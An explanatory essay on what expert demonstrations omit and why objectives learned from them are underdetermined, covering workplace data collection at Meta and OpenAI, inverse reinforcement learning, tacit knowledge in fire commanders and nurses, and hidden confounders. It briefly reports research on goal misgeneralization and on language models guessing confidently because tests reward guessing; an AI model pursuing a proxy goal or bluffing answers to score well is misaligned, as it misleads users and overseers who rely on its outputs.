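# What Expert Demonstrations Leave Out, and How That Limits the Objectives Learned from Them

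## What a demonstration records and what an objective is

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on records of skilled people at work. Each record, called a demonstration, contains what the expert observed and did at each step. Some methods copy the recorded actions. Others try to infer the objective behind them, which is what the task should achieve, including its limits and trade-offs. Developers use these methods because, for most kinds of work, nobody knows how to write the objective in a form that a computer can use. But demonstrations leave out part of what an objective needs, and collecting more of the same kind does not always supply the missing part.

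### Two attempts to record office work

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, as Roytburg reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (2026). The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered an approved list of work apps, which by Neowin's account included Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VSCode and Meta's internal assistant. Meta said that its models struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that staff could help by doing their ordinary work. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a longer-term aim of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that would "primarily do the work" while employees direct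 and review them.

The programme ran for only a couple of months. Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In early June Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and let some opt out entirely, as Tolomia reported in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (2026). Meta then paused the programme after one of its engineers found that anyone inside the company could reach the databases, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* reports that the exposed material included private conversations and performance-related information. The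 programme was still on hold in mid-September 2026. Meta said that taking part would be optional if it resumed, but had not said whether the data ever trained a model, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the recordings were.

In January 2026, OpenAI and a training-data firm, Handshake AI, were reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. Each upload paired the original request, such as a manager's instruction, with the finished file, and OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Contractors had to remove personal and confidential details first. Accounts differ on what the files were for. Outlook Business describes both training and evaluation, but in the internal document it quotes, OpenAI mentions only measuring how well models perform,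 and Abdullahi (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*, also describes a test. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what became of the uploads.

The format is widely used. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task has a request, a professional's finished work and often some reference files. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks of this kind, made by the data company Snorkel AI, with a median of six reference files compared with one in GDPval. The Joules-to-GDP records also include a grading rubric, time estimates and a second version of the work that the expert produced with AI help.

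These records omit nearly opposite things. Meta's software captured the process in fine detail but almost nothing about its purpose. A log of this sort can show that an employee opened a menu, waited nine seconds and picked the third option. It would not show what she was considering during those nine seconds, or whether her manager thought the result was any good, unless she happened to type it somewhere. Meta's logs probably also leave out some sensitive tasks, since Meta offered a pause button for them, and people may well follow different rules in those tasks.

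OpenAI's pairs contain a purpose, at least as the manager phrased it, and an outcome. They leave out every step of the demonstration in between, including abandoned drafts, checks the expert made because a figure looked odd, and conversations with colleagues. Removing confidential details may also remove the facts that explained a choice. A rubric like those in GDPWorks, Snorkel's set, restores some of the standards, but only those its writer thought to include.

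### States, actions and rewards

Suppose an accounts clerk decides whether to pay or hold each invoice. The *state*, *s*, is everything about the situation that affects the outcome, including the amount, the supplier's history and whether the invoice is genuine. An *observation*, *o*, is the part of the state that a given observer can see. The clerk and the recording software have different observations, and the software's usually includes less. The *action*, *a*, is to pay or to hold. A demonstration is a sequence *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂ and so on, where each *o* is the software's observation.

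A *policy*, written π(*a* | *s*), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function*, *r*(*s*, *a*), gives a score to taking an action in a state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard model that joins them, the Markov decision process. It adds the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

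E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + β *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + β² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ]

The reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. No such formula is readily available for scrambling an egg, an example Rawat and Rust take from earlier work on robot learning.

A reward function is different from an objective. The clerk's objective is something like paying real debts on time without losing money to fraud or insulting good suppliers. A reward function is an attempt, by a person or an algorithm, to express that objective as a score. If the attempt fails, a learning system will still optimize for the score.

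*Imitation learning* trains a policy without inferring an objective. The algorithm takes each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as the correct output, and adjusts the policy until it gives the recorded actions high probability. This is ordinary supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, and as Rawat and Rust point out, it doesn't require assuming that the expert acted well. If the clerk has a bad habit, the policy will copy it. The method also gives little guidance about situations unlike the recorded ones, because the policy doesn't represent the reasons for actions.

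*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, assumes that the expert was maximising some reward and tries to infer it. The algorithm proposes a reward function, computes how someone who maximised it would behave, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the proposal and repeats. Developers can then use the resulting reward function to train a new policy by trial and error in simulation, including in situations that no demonstration covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This case was favourable because there were many drivers, and much of what they care about, such as distance, traffic and hills, is already in the map data. An office has only one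 or two clerks, and much of what they care about is not recorded in any data.

Economists have worked on the same inference problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. One of their examples shows why inferring an objective can be worthwhile even though copying behaviour is simpler. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has hardly varied, so past behaviour contains almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. Copying past behaviour could not have produced that forecast.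 However, the forecast's accuracy depends on the estimated preferences, and more than one reward function will usually fit the same behaviour.

### Skill without the right objective

A system can perform a task skilfully and still pursue the wrong objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before, and often missed the coin. It had learned to aim for the end of the level, which during training worked as well as aiming for the coin. This agent learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, but demonstrations in which the coin never moved would also leave it unclear whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

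Most tests of AI at work measure skill. In GDPval, professionals compared finished pieces of work without knowing which came from a model, and the best of the seven models in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Models have improved a good deal since. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt supplies the full context of each task, which people in real jobs often have to work out, and that performance fell when they supplied less of it. They also left out tasks that depend heavily on knowledge people cannot easily state. A high score therefore shows that a model can meet an objective somebody else has spelled out, which is a different skill from finding the objective.

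In the GDPval results, expert graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time about which piece of work was better. Some of the disagreement is presumably noise, but some may arise because professionals in the same occupation weigh accuracy, style and layout differently, in which case they do not all share a single "expert's objective".

### Knowledge that resists telling

Asking experts to supply what a demonstration leaves out is limited by *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but cannot readily put into words. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) quotes Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher: "We can know more than we can tell." Polanyi's example was that people recognize a friend's face in a crowd at once but can say very little about how they did it.

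The investment firm Bridgewater Associates, for example, recently tested whether language models could find the items in news stories and financial documents that mattered for its investment decisions. General-purpose models were right about half the time, and better-written prompts did not help. Bridgewater then used its own experts and data to train a smaller model further, and accuracy rose to about 85 per cent, The Straits Times reports. So the experts' data contained something that their instructions had not. That does not mean anyone can now state what the experts were looking for, because their judgement is stored in the model's numerical settings, where it is about as hard to read as it was in the experts' heads.

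The builders of *expert systems*, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned from if-then rules, ran into the problem decades earlier. MYCIN, written at Stanford, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Its builders had no large archive of doctors' decisions and no learning algorithm that could have made much use of one, so they had to get the rules by talking to specialists. An engineer would draft rules with a specialist, run the program on a case, show the specialist the answer and ask what had gone wrong. By 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, was describing knowledge acquisition as its bottleneck. Expert-system builders met the difficulty first largely because a missing rule led the program to give a bad answer or none, and somebody had to go back to the specialist. A policy that imitates an expert will produce some plausible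 action in every situation, so the same gap in knowledge can go unnoticed for a long time.

Even a correct rule could lack its reason. William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and described the result in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule kept the antibiotic tetracycline from young children because the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. The program recorded neither this reason nor how to weigh it against the need for treatment. MYCIN could follow the rule without them, but a doctor who knows the reason can also see when to break the rule, since stained teeth matter less than an infection that might kill.

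Some builders tried to avoid the interviews by having programs learn from cases. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one from a plant pathologist's account and one that a program derived from diagnosed examples, and the program's rules did better. Learning from demonstration likewise spares experts from having to explain what they do, but it loses whatever reasons their explanations would have supplied.

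Psychologists meanwhile worked on better ways to question experts. *Cognitive task analysis* (CTA) is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, know and decide while doing a task. One of these, the critical decision method, is an interview that goes back over a single real incident several times. Much of CTA developed alongside *naturalistic decision-making* (NDM), the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, often under time pressure. Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s and expected to hear how they chose between options, but the commanders mostly denied making such choices. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them and did the first workable thing that came to mind. If much expert work is like this, a record of an expert's actions leaves out the step that mostly determined them, which was recognising the kind of situation.

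### How part of an objective goes missing

The clerk's invoices can show three separate ways in which this happens. They call for different remedies, and people often run them together.

**The record omits part of what the expert saw.** Suppose 200 invoices look alike on screen, and the clerk holds ten of them because the person who phoned about each one sounded wrong. The software did not record the calls, so the data show identical invoices treated differently for no visible reason. Rawat and Rust note that in the standard model the best policy almost always picks a single action in each state, yet people's recorded choices look random. Economists account for this by assuming that the observer sees only part of what the person saw. A policy that imitates the clerk can do no better than give every such invoice a 5 per cent chance of being held. Over the next 200 it would hold about ten,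 as the clerk would, but on average only 0.5 of the clerk's ten would be among them. More months of the same recording would make the 5 per cent estimate more precise but would not help the policy choose which invoices to hold.

**The record fits several objectives.** Suppose the software captures everything the clerk sees and hears, and the clerk holds every invoice above $10,000 until the end of the month. The purpose might be to leave time for fraud checks or to keep cash in the bank. Both objectives lead to the same actions in these months, so recording more months like them won't show which one the clerk has. If a large invoice came in that the clerk had already verified, in a month when cash was short, the clerk would pay it under the first objective but hold it under the second.

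**The deciding situation never occurred.** The clerk would never pay a company under sanctions, whatever the discount. No such company has ever sent an invoice, so nothing the clerk did shows this limit. The same goes for what to do when the payment system crashes halfway through a batch, if it has never crashed while the software was running.

In practice these overlap, since a situation that never came up is often the one that would have distinguished two objectives. They still need different remedies. Recording the clerk's phone calls would address the callers who sounded wrong, but not the sanctioned company. That case never came up, so somebody has to invent it and ask the clerk about it.

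## Cues the expert acts on that the record does not contain

The accounts clerk who thought some callers sounded wrong is invented, but psychologists have found that experienced people in real jobs also act on cues that nobody writes down. Some of them cannot name those cues until an interviewer takes them back through a particular incident.

### From recognition to action

Gary Klein explained the fire commanders' answers with the *recognition-primed decision model*, in which an experienced person recognises a situation as typical of its kind. The person then knows which goals are achievable, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what the usual response is. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, described three forms of the model, which differ in how much the person checks between recognising the situation and acting.

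In the automatic form, the expert acts without first testing the response. A commander sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, and calls a second alarm. In the verified form, the expert tests the usual response by imagining it. The leader of a rescue team knows what he wants to do, but imagines it once or twice before giving the order. In the serial form, the expert may consider several responses, one at a time. A commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass first thought of the usual harness and realised that it would not work. He rejected another standard piece of equipment, then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it, and went ahead. He considered only whether each option would work and never compared the three.

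A log of these incidents would include a second alarm, an order and a rescue with a ladder belt, but would omit the harness and the reason for rejecting it. A learner would need that reason to judge whether a harness would work in the next overpass rescue.

Expectations are especially hard to record, because the cue may be something that fails to happen. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not die down as it should have, and the living room was hotter and quieter than such a fire would make it. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about. A thermometer in the living room would have recorded the temperature, but not the knowledge of kitchen fires that made the temperature a cue.

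The evidence for the model comes mostly from interviews after the event. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that researchers have since found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations. Still, a commander who remembers considering one option may have dismissed others too quickly to notice, so the interviews are better evidence that commanders rely mainly on recognition than that they make no comparisons. If the model is roughly right, it also creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. A commander who takes the first workable option may never have thought of a better one, but an algorithm that assumes he compared every option will infer that he disliked the better one.

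### What nurses saw in newborn infants

The best-known study of unrecorded cues, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter's *Critical Decision Method* (1993), drew on interviews with 19 nurses in neonatal intensive care, who look after premature and very sick newborns. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the nurses could not at first describe how they did it. The interviewers then took them through specific incidents and identified a set of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

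In one of the incidents, an experienced nurse was supervising a trainee near the end of a shift when she walked past an incubator and noticed that the infant's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. The chart showed that the infant's temperature was unstable, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. The trainee thought the baby seemed sleepy, and had turned up the heat in the incubator after noticing the temperature fall over four readings. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures.

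If a hospital trained a system on that chart and enough others with known outcomes, the algorithm might well learn what four falling temperature readings mean, which the trainee had not. It could not learn about the mottled skin, which started the episode, unless someone had written it down. The chart also records the trainee's adjustment of the heat, so it contains two demonstrations, and an imitation algorithm would copy both women unless someone told it which one to prefer.

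*The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) notes that an independent sample of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. According to Kahneman and Klein, a follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training course. This is good evidence that nurses share these cues, but it doesn't show how often an infant with a given cue is infected.

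A second study, Militello's *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), gives more detailed figures. It covers necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of an infant's bowel dies, and which then killed 20 to 40 per cent of the infants who had it. Militello interviewed 14 nurses nominated as experts by their managers, with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care, and five less experienced nurses, with an average of two. In each interview, which lasted one and a half to two hours, she first asked about a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease, then about false alarms and missed cases. She divided the accounts wherever the nurse's assessment of the infant changed, which gave 117 shifts, an average of 3.8 per incident. She then counted the cues that nurses mentioned at each of four levels of concern.

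An increase in the infant's girth came up in 29 per cent of shifts at the lowest level of concern, 45 and 44 per cent at the two middle levels, and 19 per cent at the highest. Pauses in breathing and slowing of the heart were not common cues at the lowest level but came up in 58 per cent of shifts at the third. Nurses could explain away almost any early sign on its own. They became worried when signs from the gut appeared together with signs of infection, and they judged each sign against what was normal for that baby. One cue on Militello's list is "look of the baby", for which a chart has no obvious column. The nursing textbooks she consulted often listed the signs without separating early from late ones.

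Militello expected the two groups to assess infants differently but found few differences. She suggested that two years may be long enough to learn the skill. The smaller group had only five nurses, so the study could also have missed a fairly large difference. Either way, the result does not support the idea that only veterans rely on such cues, and a developer could not avoid the problem by recording less experienced people.

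Two coders checked a sample of 24 shifts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.81 for the cues but only 0.50 for the nurses' actions. The coders found the actions the hardest part of these accounts to classify, even though people who work with demonstrations tend to treat the action as the reliable part of the record.

### What the learner gets is an average

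Call *u* the cue that the expert uses and the record lacks. The expert's policy is then π_E(*a* | *o*, *u*), because her action depends on both what is recorded and what is not. The learner sees only *o* and *a*. With unlimited demonstrations and a perfect algorithm, an imitation policy based on *o* converges to

π(*a* | *o*) = Σᵤ P(*u* | *o*) π_E(*a* | *o*, *u*)

For each recorded situation, the learner averages what the expert does under every possible value of the hidden cue, weighted by how common each value is in such situations.

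In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 infants, 100 have mottled skin. A nurse orders a blood test for 80 of those 100 (80 per cent) and for 45 of the other 900 (5 per cent), but nobody records skin colour. The record shows that 125 infants, or 12.5 per cent, were tested, and it contains nothing that distinguishes them from the rest.

A policy that reproduces this rate will spread its tests at random, like the one that copied the clerk, and on average only 12.5 of them will go to mottled infants. If the developer makes the policy always take its most probable action, which is common in practice, it will order no tests at all, because 12.5 per cent is less than half. It will still match the nurse's decisions for 87.5 per cent of the infants. A policy that had colour as an input and tested every mottled infant and no others would match her decisions for 93.5 per cent. On held-out records, the developer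 would therefore see a gap of six percentage points between a policy that finds the infants she was worried about and one that tests nobody.

Inferring a reward function from the same record goes wrong in a different way. Researchers often convert choice frequencies into preferences with the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the nurse orders a test. In the simplest model of a single choice, the log-odds equal the reward for testing minus the reward for not testing, so a positive value means the nurse prefers to test.

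| | Infants | Tested | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled | 100 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Not mottled | 900 | 5% | −2.94 |
| All, as recorded | 1,000 | 12.5% | −1.95 |

From the record, the algorithm estimates the nurse's preference for testing at −1.95 for every infant, meaning that she prefers not to test. This has the wrong sign for the mottled infants. Her average preference, weighting her two true values by the number of infants, is −2.51. The estimate differs from this average because log-odds are not linear in probability.

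Recording something correlated with colour helps, but it creates a new error. Say that temperature is unstable in 60 per cent of mottled infants and 10 per cent of the others, and that the nurse ignores temperature. Her records will show tests for 35 per cent of the infants with unstable temperatures and 8.5 per cent of the rest. A policy trained on them will find more of the right infants. A reward function fitted to them will give temperature a large weight, though she gives it none. Both work tolerably while temperature and colour remain correlated. If the ward then buys incubators with faulty heaters, unstable temperature becomes a poor guide to colour, and the learned policy orders tests that the nurse would not.

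### Which missing cues matter

Some missing cues are harmless. If the nurse had decided by tossing a coin instead of looking at colour, a learner that tossed its own coin would do just as well. But colour is linked to infection, which affects how the infant fares whatever the nurse orders. Statisticians call a variable that influences both the action and the outcome a *confounder*. When a confounder is hidden, a learner that faithfully copies the expert's behaviour can perform much worse than the expert.

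*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives a test for whether a learner can match an expert who acts on cues missing from the record. In one of its examples, a driver brakes on seeing the tail lights of the car in front, but the drone filming the traffic from above can't see them. The test takes a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, removes the arrows that leave the action, and checks whether the variables available to the learner block every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. If they do, a learner that matches the expert's action frequencies, given those variables, will get the same results as the expert. The learner can therefore do without the tail lights if their only other effect on the outcome, besides prompting the driver to brake, is through speeds and distances that the drone records.

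The test is provably exact when only the diagram is known. When the test fails, the frequencies in the data sometimes still allow a successful policy. The test is difficult to use in practice because somebody has to draw the diagram, and to include tail lights or mottled skin they must already suspect that the expert uses them. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that without such detailed knowledge, a learner in a standard decision process with hidden confounders cannot in general match the expert, though it can in some special cases.

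Adding variables to the record can make the learned policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that receives the light as an input can predict braking well from the light alone, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. When that policy drives the car, it fails to start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road, so it drives better even though it fits the recordings less well.

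De Haan and colleagues tested imitation policies that received an extra input, the expert's previous action, in two simulated control tasks and several Atari games. These policies fitted the demonstrations but performed worse than policies without the extra input. They called this *causal misidentification*, meaning that the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on its cause. To fix this, they trained one policy that could work from any subset of its inputs, then searched for the right subset by trying some of them in the game or asking the expert about selected situations. Neither search method is possible with only a fixed set of recordings.

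Here the record contained everything the expert used, plus something she did not use. But missing cues and extra information make each other's effects worse, because when the cue she acted on is missing, a consequence of her decision may be the best remaining predictor of that decision.

### When history or interaction repairs the fault

A cue that lasts can leave traces elsewhere in the record. An infant with an infection may have an unstable temperature on the second day and a positive culture on the third, so a learner that uses the whole history can infer part of what the nurse saw at a glance. But the history also contains past actions, which creates a problem.

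In the invented ward, suppose that each infant's colour stays the same from one day to the next and the nurse decides anew each day whom to test. Of the infants she tested yesterday, 64 per cent are mottled, so she will test 53 per cent of that group again today, against about 7 per cent of the infants she did not test. An imitation policy given the test history will learn both rates, and both accurately describe her decisions. When the policy takes over the ward, it chooses infants at random on the first day, so only 10 per cent of those it tests are mottled. On the second day it still orders another test for 53 per cent of them, because it treats yesterday's tests as evidence of colour even though it chose those infants at random.

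*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this error in sequence models, including language models, and calls it an auto-suggestive delusion. The expert's past actions are evidence about what the expert saw. A model trained only on the expert's records does not learn to distinguish those actions from its own, so it can wrongly treat its own past actions as the same kind of evidence.

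Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, asked when a learner can overcome the lack of a cue that the expert had. They considered tasks in which the hidden cue stays fixed and events gradually reveal it, so a learner with a long enough history could eventually act as the expert would. They compared training on fixed recordings with training in which the learner acts and sees the consequences. The interactive methods can learn to recover from early mistakes, and Swamy and colleagues proved that they cope better with such tasks. Learners trained on recordings alone tended to keep repeating whatever they had done first. In several simulated control tasks, access to history made these learners perform worse, while the interactive learners used it to identify the hidden cue.

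Some interactive methods need an expert to say what she would have done in the situations the learner reaches. Others need only a simulator in which to compare the learner's behaviour with the expert's. Both kinds take time within each case to make up for the missing cue, and they can do so only if the cue affects later observations. For a newborn with sepsis, the first hours matter a great deal, and later readings arrive too late to help with the first decision.

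Longer recordings of the same expert would not teach an imitator to look for the missing cue, because an expert who can see the cue has no need to look for it. The nurse never asks a colleague what colour the infant is, so her demonstrations contain no examples of finding out. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small task. An agent faces several doors. One hides a large reward, others hide a penalty, and a further door always gives a modest reward to an agent that works out its code. The expert can see where the large reward is and walks straight to it. An imitator that cannot see it learns to open the uncoded doors at random, again averaging over *u*, and mostly gets the penalty. The coded door would be the right choice for the imitator, but the expert never had a reason to use it. Weihs and colleagues got better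 results by having the agent imitate the expert where it could reproduce the expert's choices and learn by trial and error where it could not.

More recent work has mostly narrowed down the conditions under which the problem can be repaired. *A Unifying Framework for Causal Imitation Learning with Hidden Confounders* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hidden variable that earlier methods tended to treat one at a time. Some are visible to the expert but not to the learner, such as the infant's colour. Others are hidden from both but still affect the recorded situations and actions, as a gust of wind might with a drone pilot. The method borrows *instrumental variables* from economics, using history from before the current disturbance to separate the expert's real response from the misleading correlation that the disturbance creates. It outperformed earlier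 methods in simulated tasks, but it assumes that each disturbance dies out within a known number of steps, which may not hold for a nurse's decisions on a ward.

In simulation, developers can train a robot expert that sees the full state, then have a learner with poorer sensors imitate it. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found in *To Distill or Decide?* that whether this beat ordinary trial and error depended on how random the simulated world was. They also found that the best expert with full information was not always the best one to copy. That fits the case of the doors, where a slightly less certain expert would have left more useful demonstrations.

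The trouble with history may also depend on the type of model. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that some recent robot policies use past actions too little, the opposite of the fault Swamy and colleagues described. Training these policies to predict past actions as well as future ones roughly tripled their performance on tasks that needed a long memory. In most of these tasks, the demonstrator's information was somewhere in the history. The method does not help when the cameras never captured that information.

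### Language models and facts they do not know

Companies usually turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it to imitate good answers that people write to sample questions, a step called *fine-tuning*. A writer may know or look up a fact that the model did not learn in its earlier training. That fact is *u* here. The training example contains the question and a confident, specific answer, but not what made the confidence reasonable.

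John Schulman, then at OpenAI, warned in a 2023 lecture that training a model to give an answer teaches it to guess if it lacks the relevant information, and that training it to reply "I don't know" teaches it to withhold the information if it has it. The right example therefore depends on what information the model already has, which the person writing the answers cannot see.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models and short factual questions. They asked the model each question many times, with varying prompts, and sorted the facts by how often it answered correctly, counting those it never got right as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. As it learned them,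 its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number learned, and it began to get wrong some facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided most of this loss, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones.

The experiment measured accuracy in a model that always had to answer, so it is more direct evidence of a rise in false answers than of a learned habit of bluffing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit more directly. As test questions became less familiar, the models' answers became more like the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on confident facts for those questions made up confident answers of the same type. When the researchers replaced those facts with admissions of ignorance,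 the models admitted ignorance on unfamiliar test questions too. This is quite similar to the ward example, where the learner cannot tell the infants apart and falls back on the average treatment.

Fine-tuning on more accurate answers can even make a model less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to write biographies. Some training examples came from a model with access to reference documents, and others came from the model to be fine-tuned, working unaided. The first set was more accurate, but training on it produced a less accurate model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) likewise adopts the principle that fine-tuning should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta's developers questioned the model about passages from its own training data and trained it to decline questions it consistently got wrong.

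Results from 2025 suggest that demonstrations are only part of the cause of confident errors. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, in *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies. The models began making confident errors about unfamiliar people at about the same stage as they learned facts about familiar ones, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly damaged what the models remembered about the old ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also point to scoring. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining, and cleaning the demonstrations would not remove that incentive.

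Developers have a more direct remedy when the writer looked something up. They can include the document in the training example with the question. The model then learns to answer from a source in its input, and it can do the same later if a search tool supplies one. Similarly, a camera over the incubator would record the colour the nurse sees, though the hospital would first have to learn that she was looking at colour.

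## Why the same demonstrations fit many objectives

Suppose the hospital installs the camera, so that the record contains everything the nurse sees, and the record covers enough infants for an algorithm to work out her policy exactly, including how often she orders a test for each combination of signs. Her policy still would not show what she is trying to achieve, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. Some of them would make a system behave quite unlike her if something about the ward changed.

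### A reward of zero fits any behaviour

When Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they started by characterising all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the state. Let *a*₁ be the action that the expert takes in state *s*, and let *V*(*s*′) be the total reward she can expect from the next state onwards if she keeps to her policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture in a robot-learning course, derives the condition. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every state *s* and every other action *a*,

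Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

where each sum runs over the possible next states. So her action must lead, on average, to states at least as good as those that any other action would lead to.

If the reward is zero everywhere, *V* is zero in every state and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. This holds for any behavior, whether a clerk pays every invoice or shreds them all.

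A reward of zero everywhere is useless to a developer because every policy maximises it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains that Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing, from all the rewards that fit, the one that most distinguishes the expert's policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose, but nothing in the demonstrations shows that the expert's own reward has this property. Cao and colleagues point out that if rewards can also depend on actions, a learner could assign any positive reward to whatever the expert did and zero to everything else.

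### What a noisy expert reveals

Most current methods assume that the expert is slightly random, and that she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. This helps, because how often she chooses an action now shows how strongly she prefers it. The usual model consists of three equations, known as the soft Bellman equations:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[ *V*(*s*′) ]

*V*(*s*) = ln Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

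π(*a* | *s*) = exp( *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) )

*Q* is the value of taking an action and everything that follows from it. *V* is a smoothed version of the highest *Q* available in a state. The last equation implies that the log-odds between two actions equal the difference between their *Q* values. For the nurse's single decision to test or not, this was the difference between two rewards. In a task with several steps, it also includes the difference in the value of what follows each action, and behaviour reveals only the sum of these two differences.

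If every state offers the same number of actions, a reward of zero now predicts that the expert chooses at random, so it no longer fits a real one. But a large family of rewards still does. Attach any number Φ(*s*) to each state and define a new reward

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β E[ Φ(*s*′) ]

This change is called *potential shaping*. Along any path, the amount subtracted at one step is added back at the next, so everything cancels except the Φ of the starting state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that the noisy expert's behaviour also stays the same. Shaping raises *Q*(*s*, *a*) by Φ(*s*) for every action in a state, so it does not change the differences between the actions' *Q* values, and the policy depends only on those differences.

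Cao and colleagues proved that, in a given environment with a known discount factor and amount of noise, two rewards produce the same noisy policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits two economists, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, with the equivalent result in 2002. With 1,000 states and five actions in each, for example, a reward function has 5,000 numbers. The policy supplies only 4,000 independent ones, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 1,000 numbers free, one for each state, however long the recording goes on.

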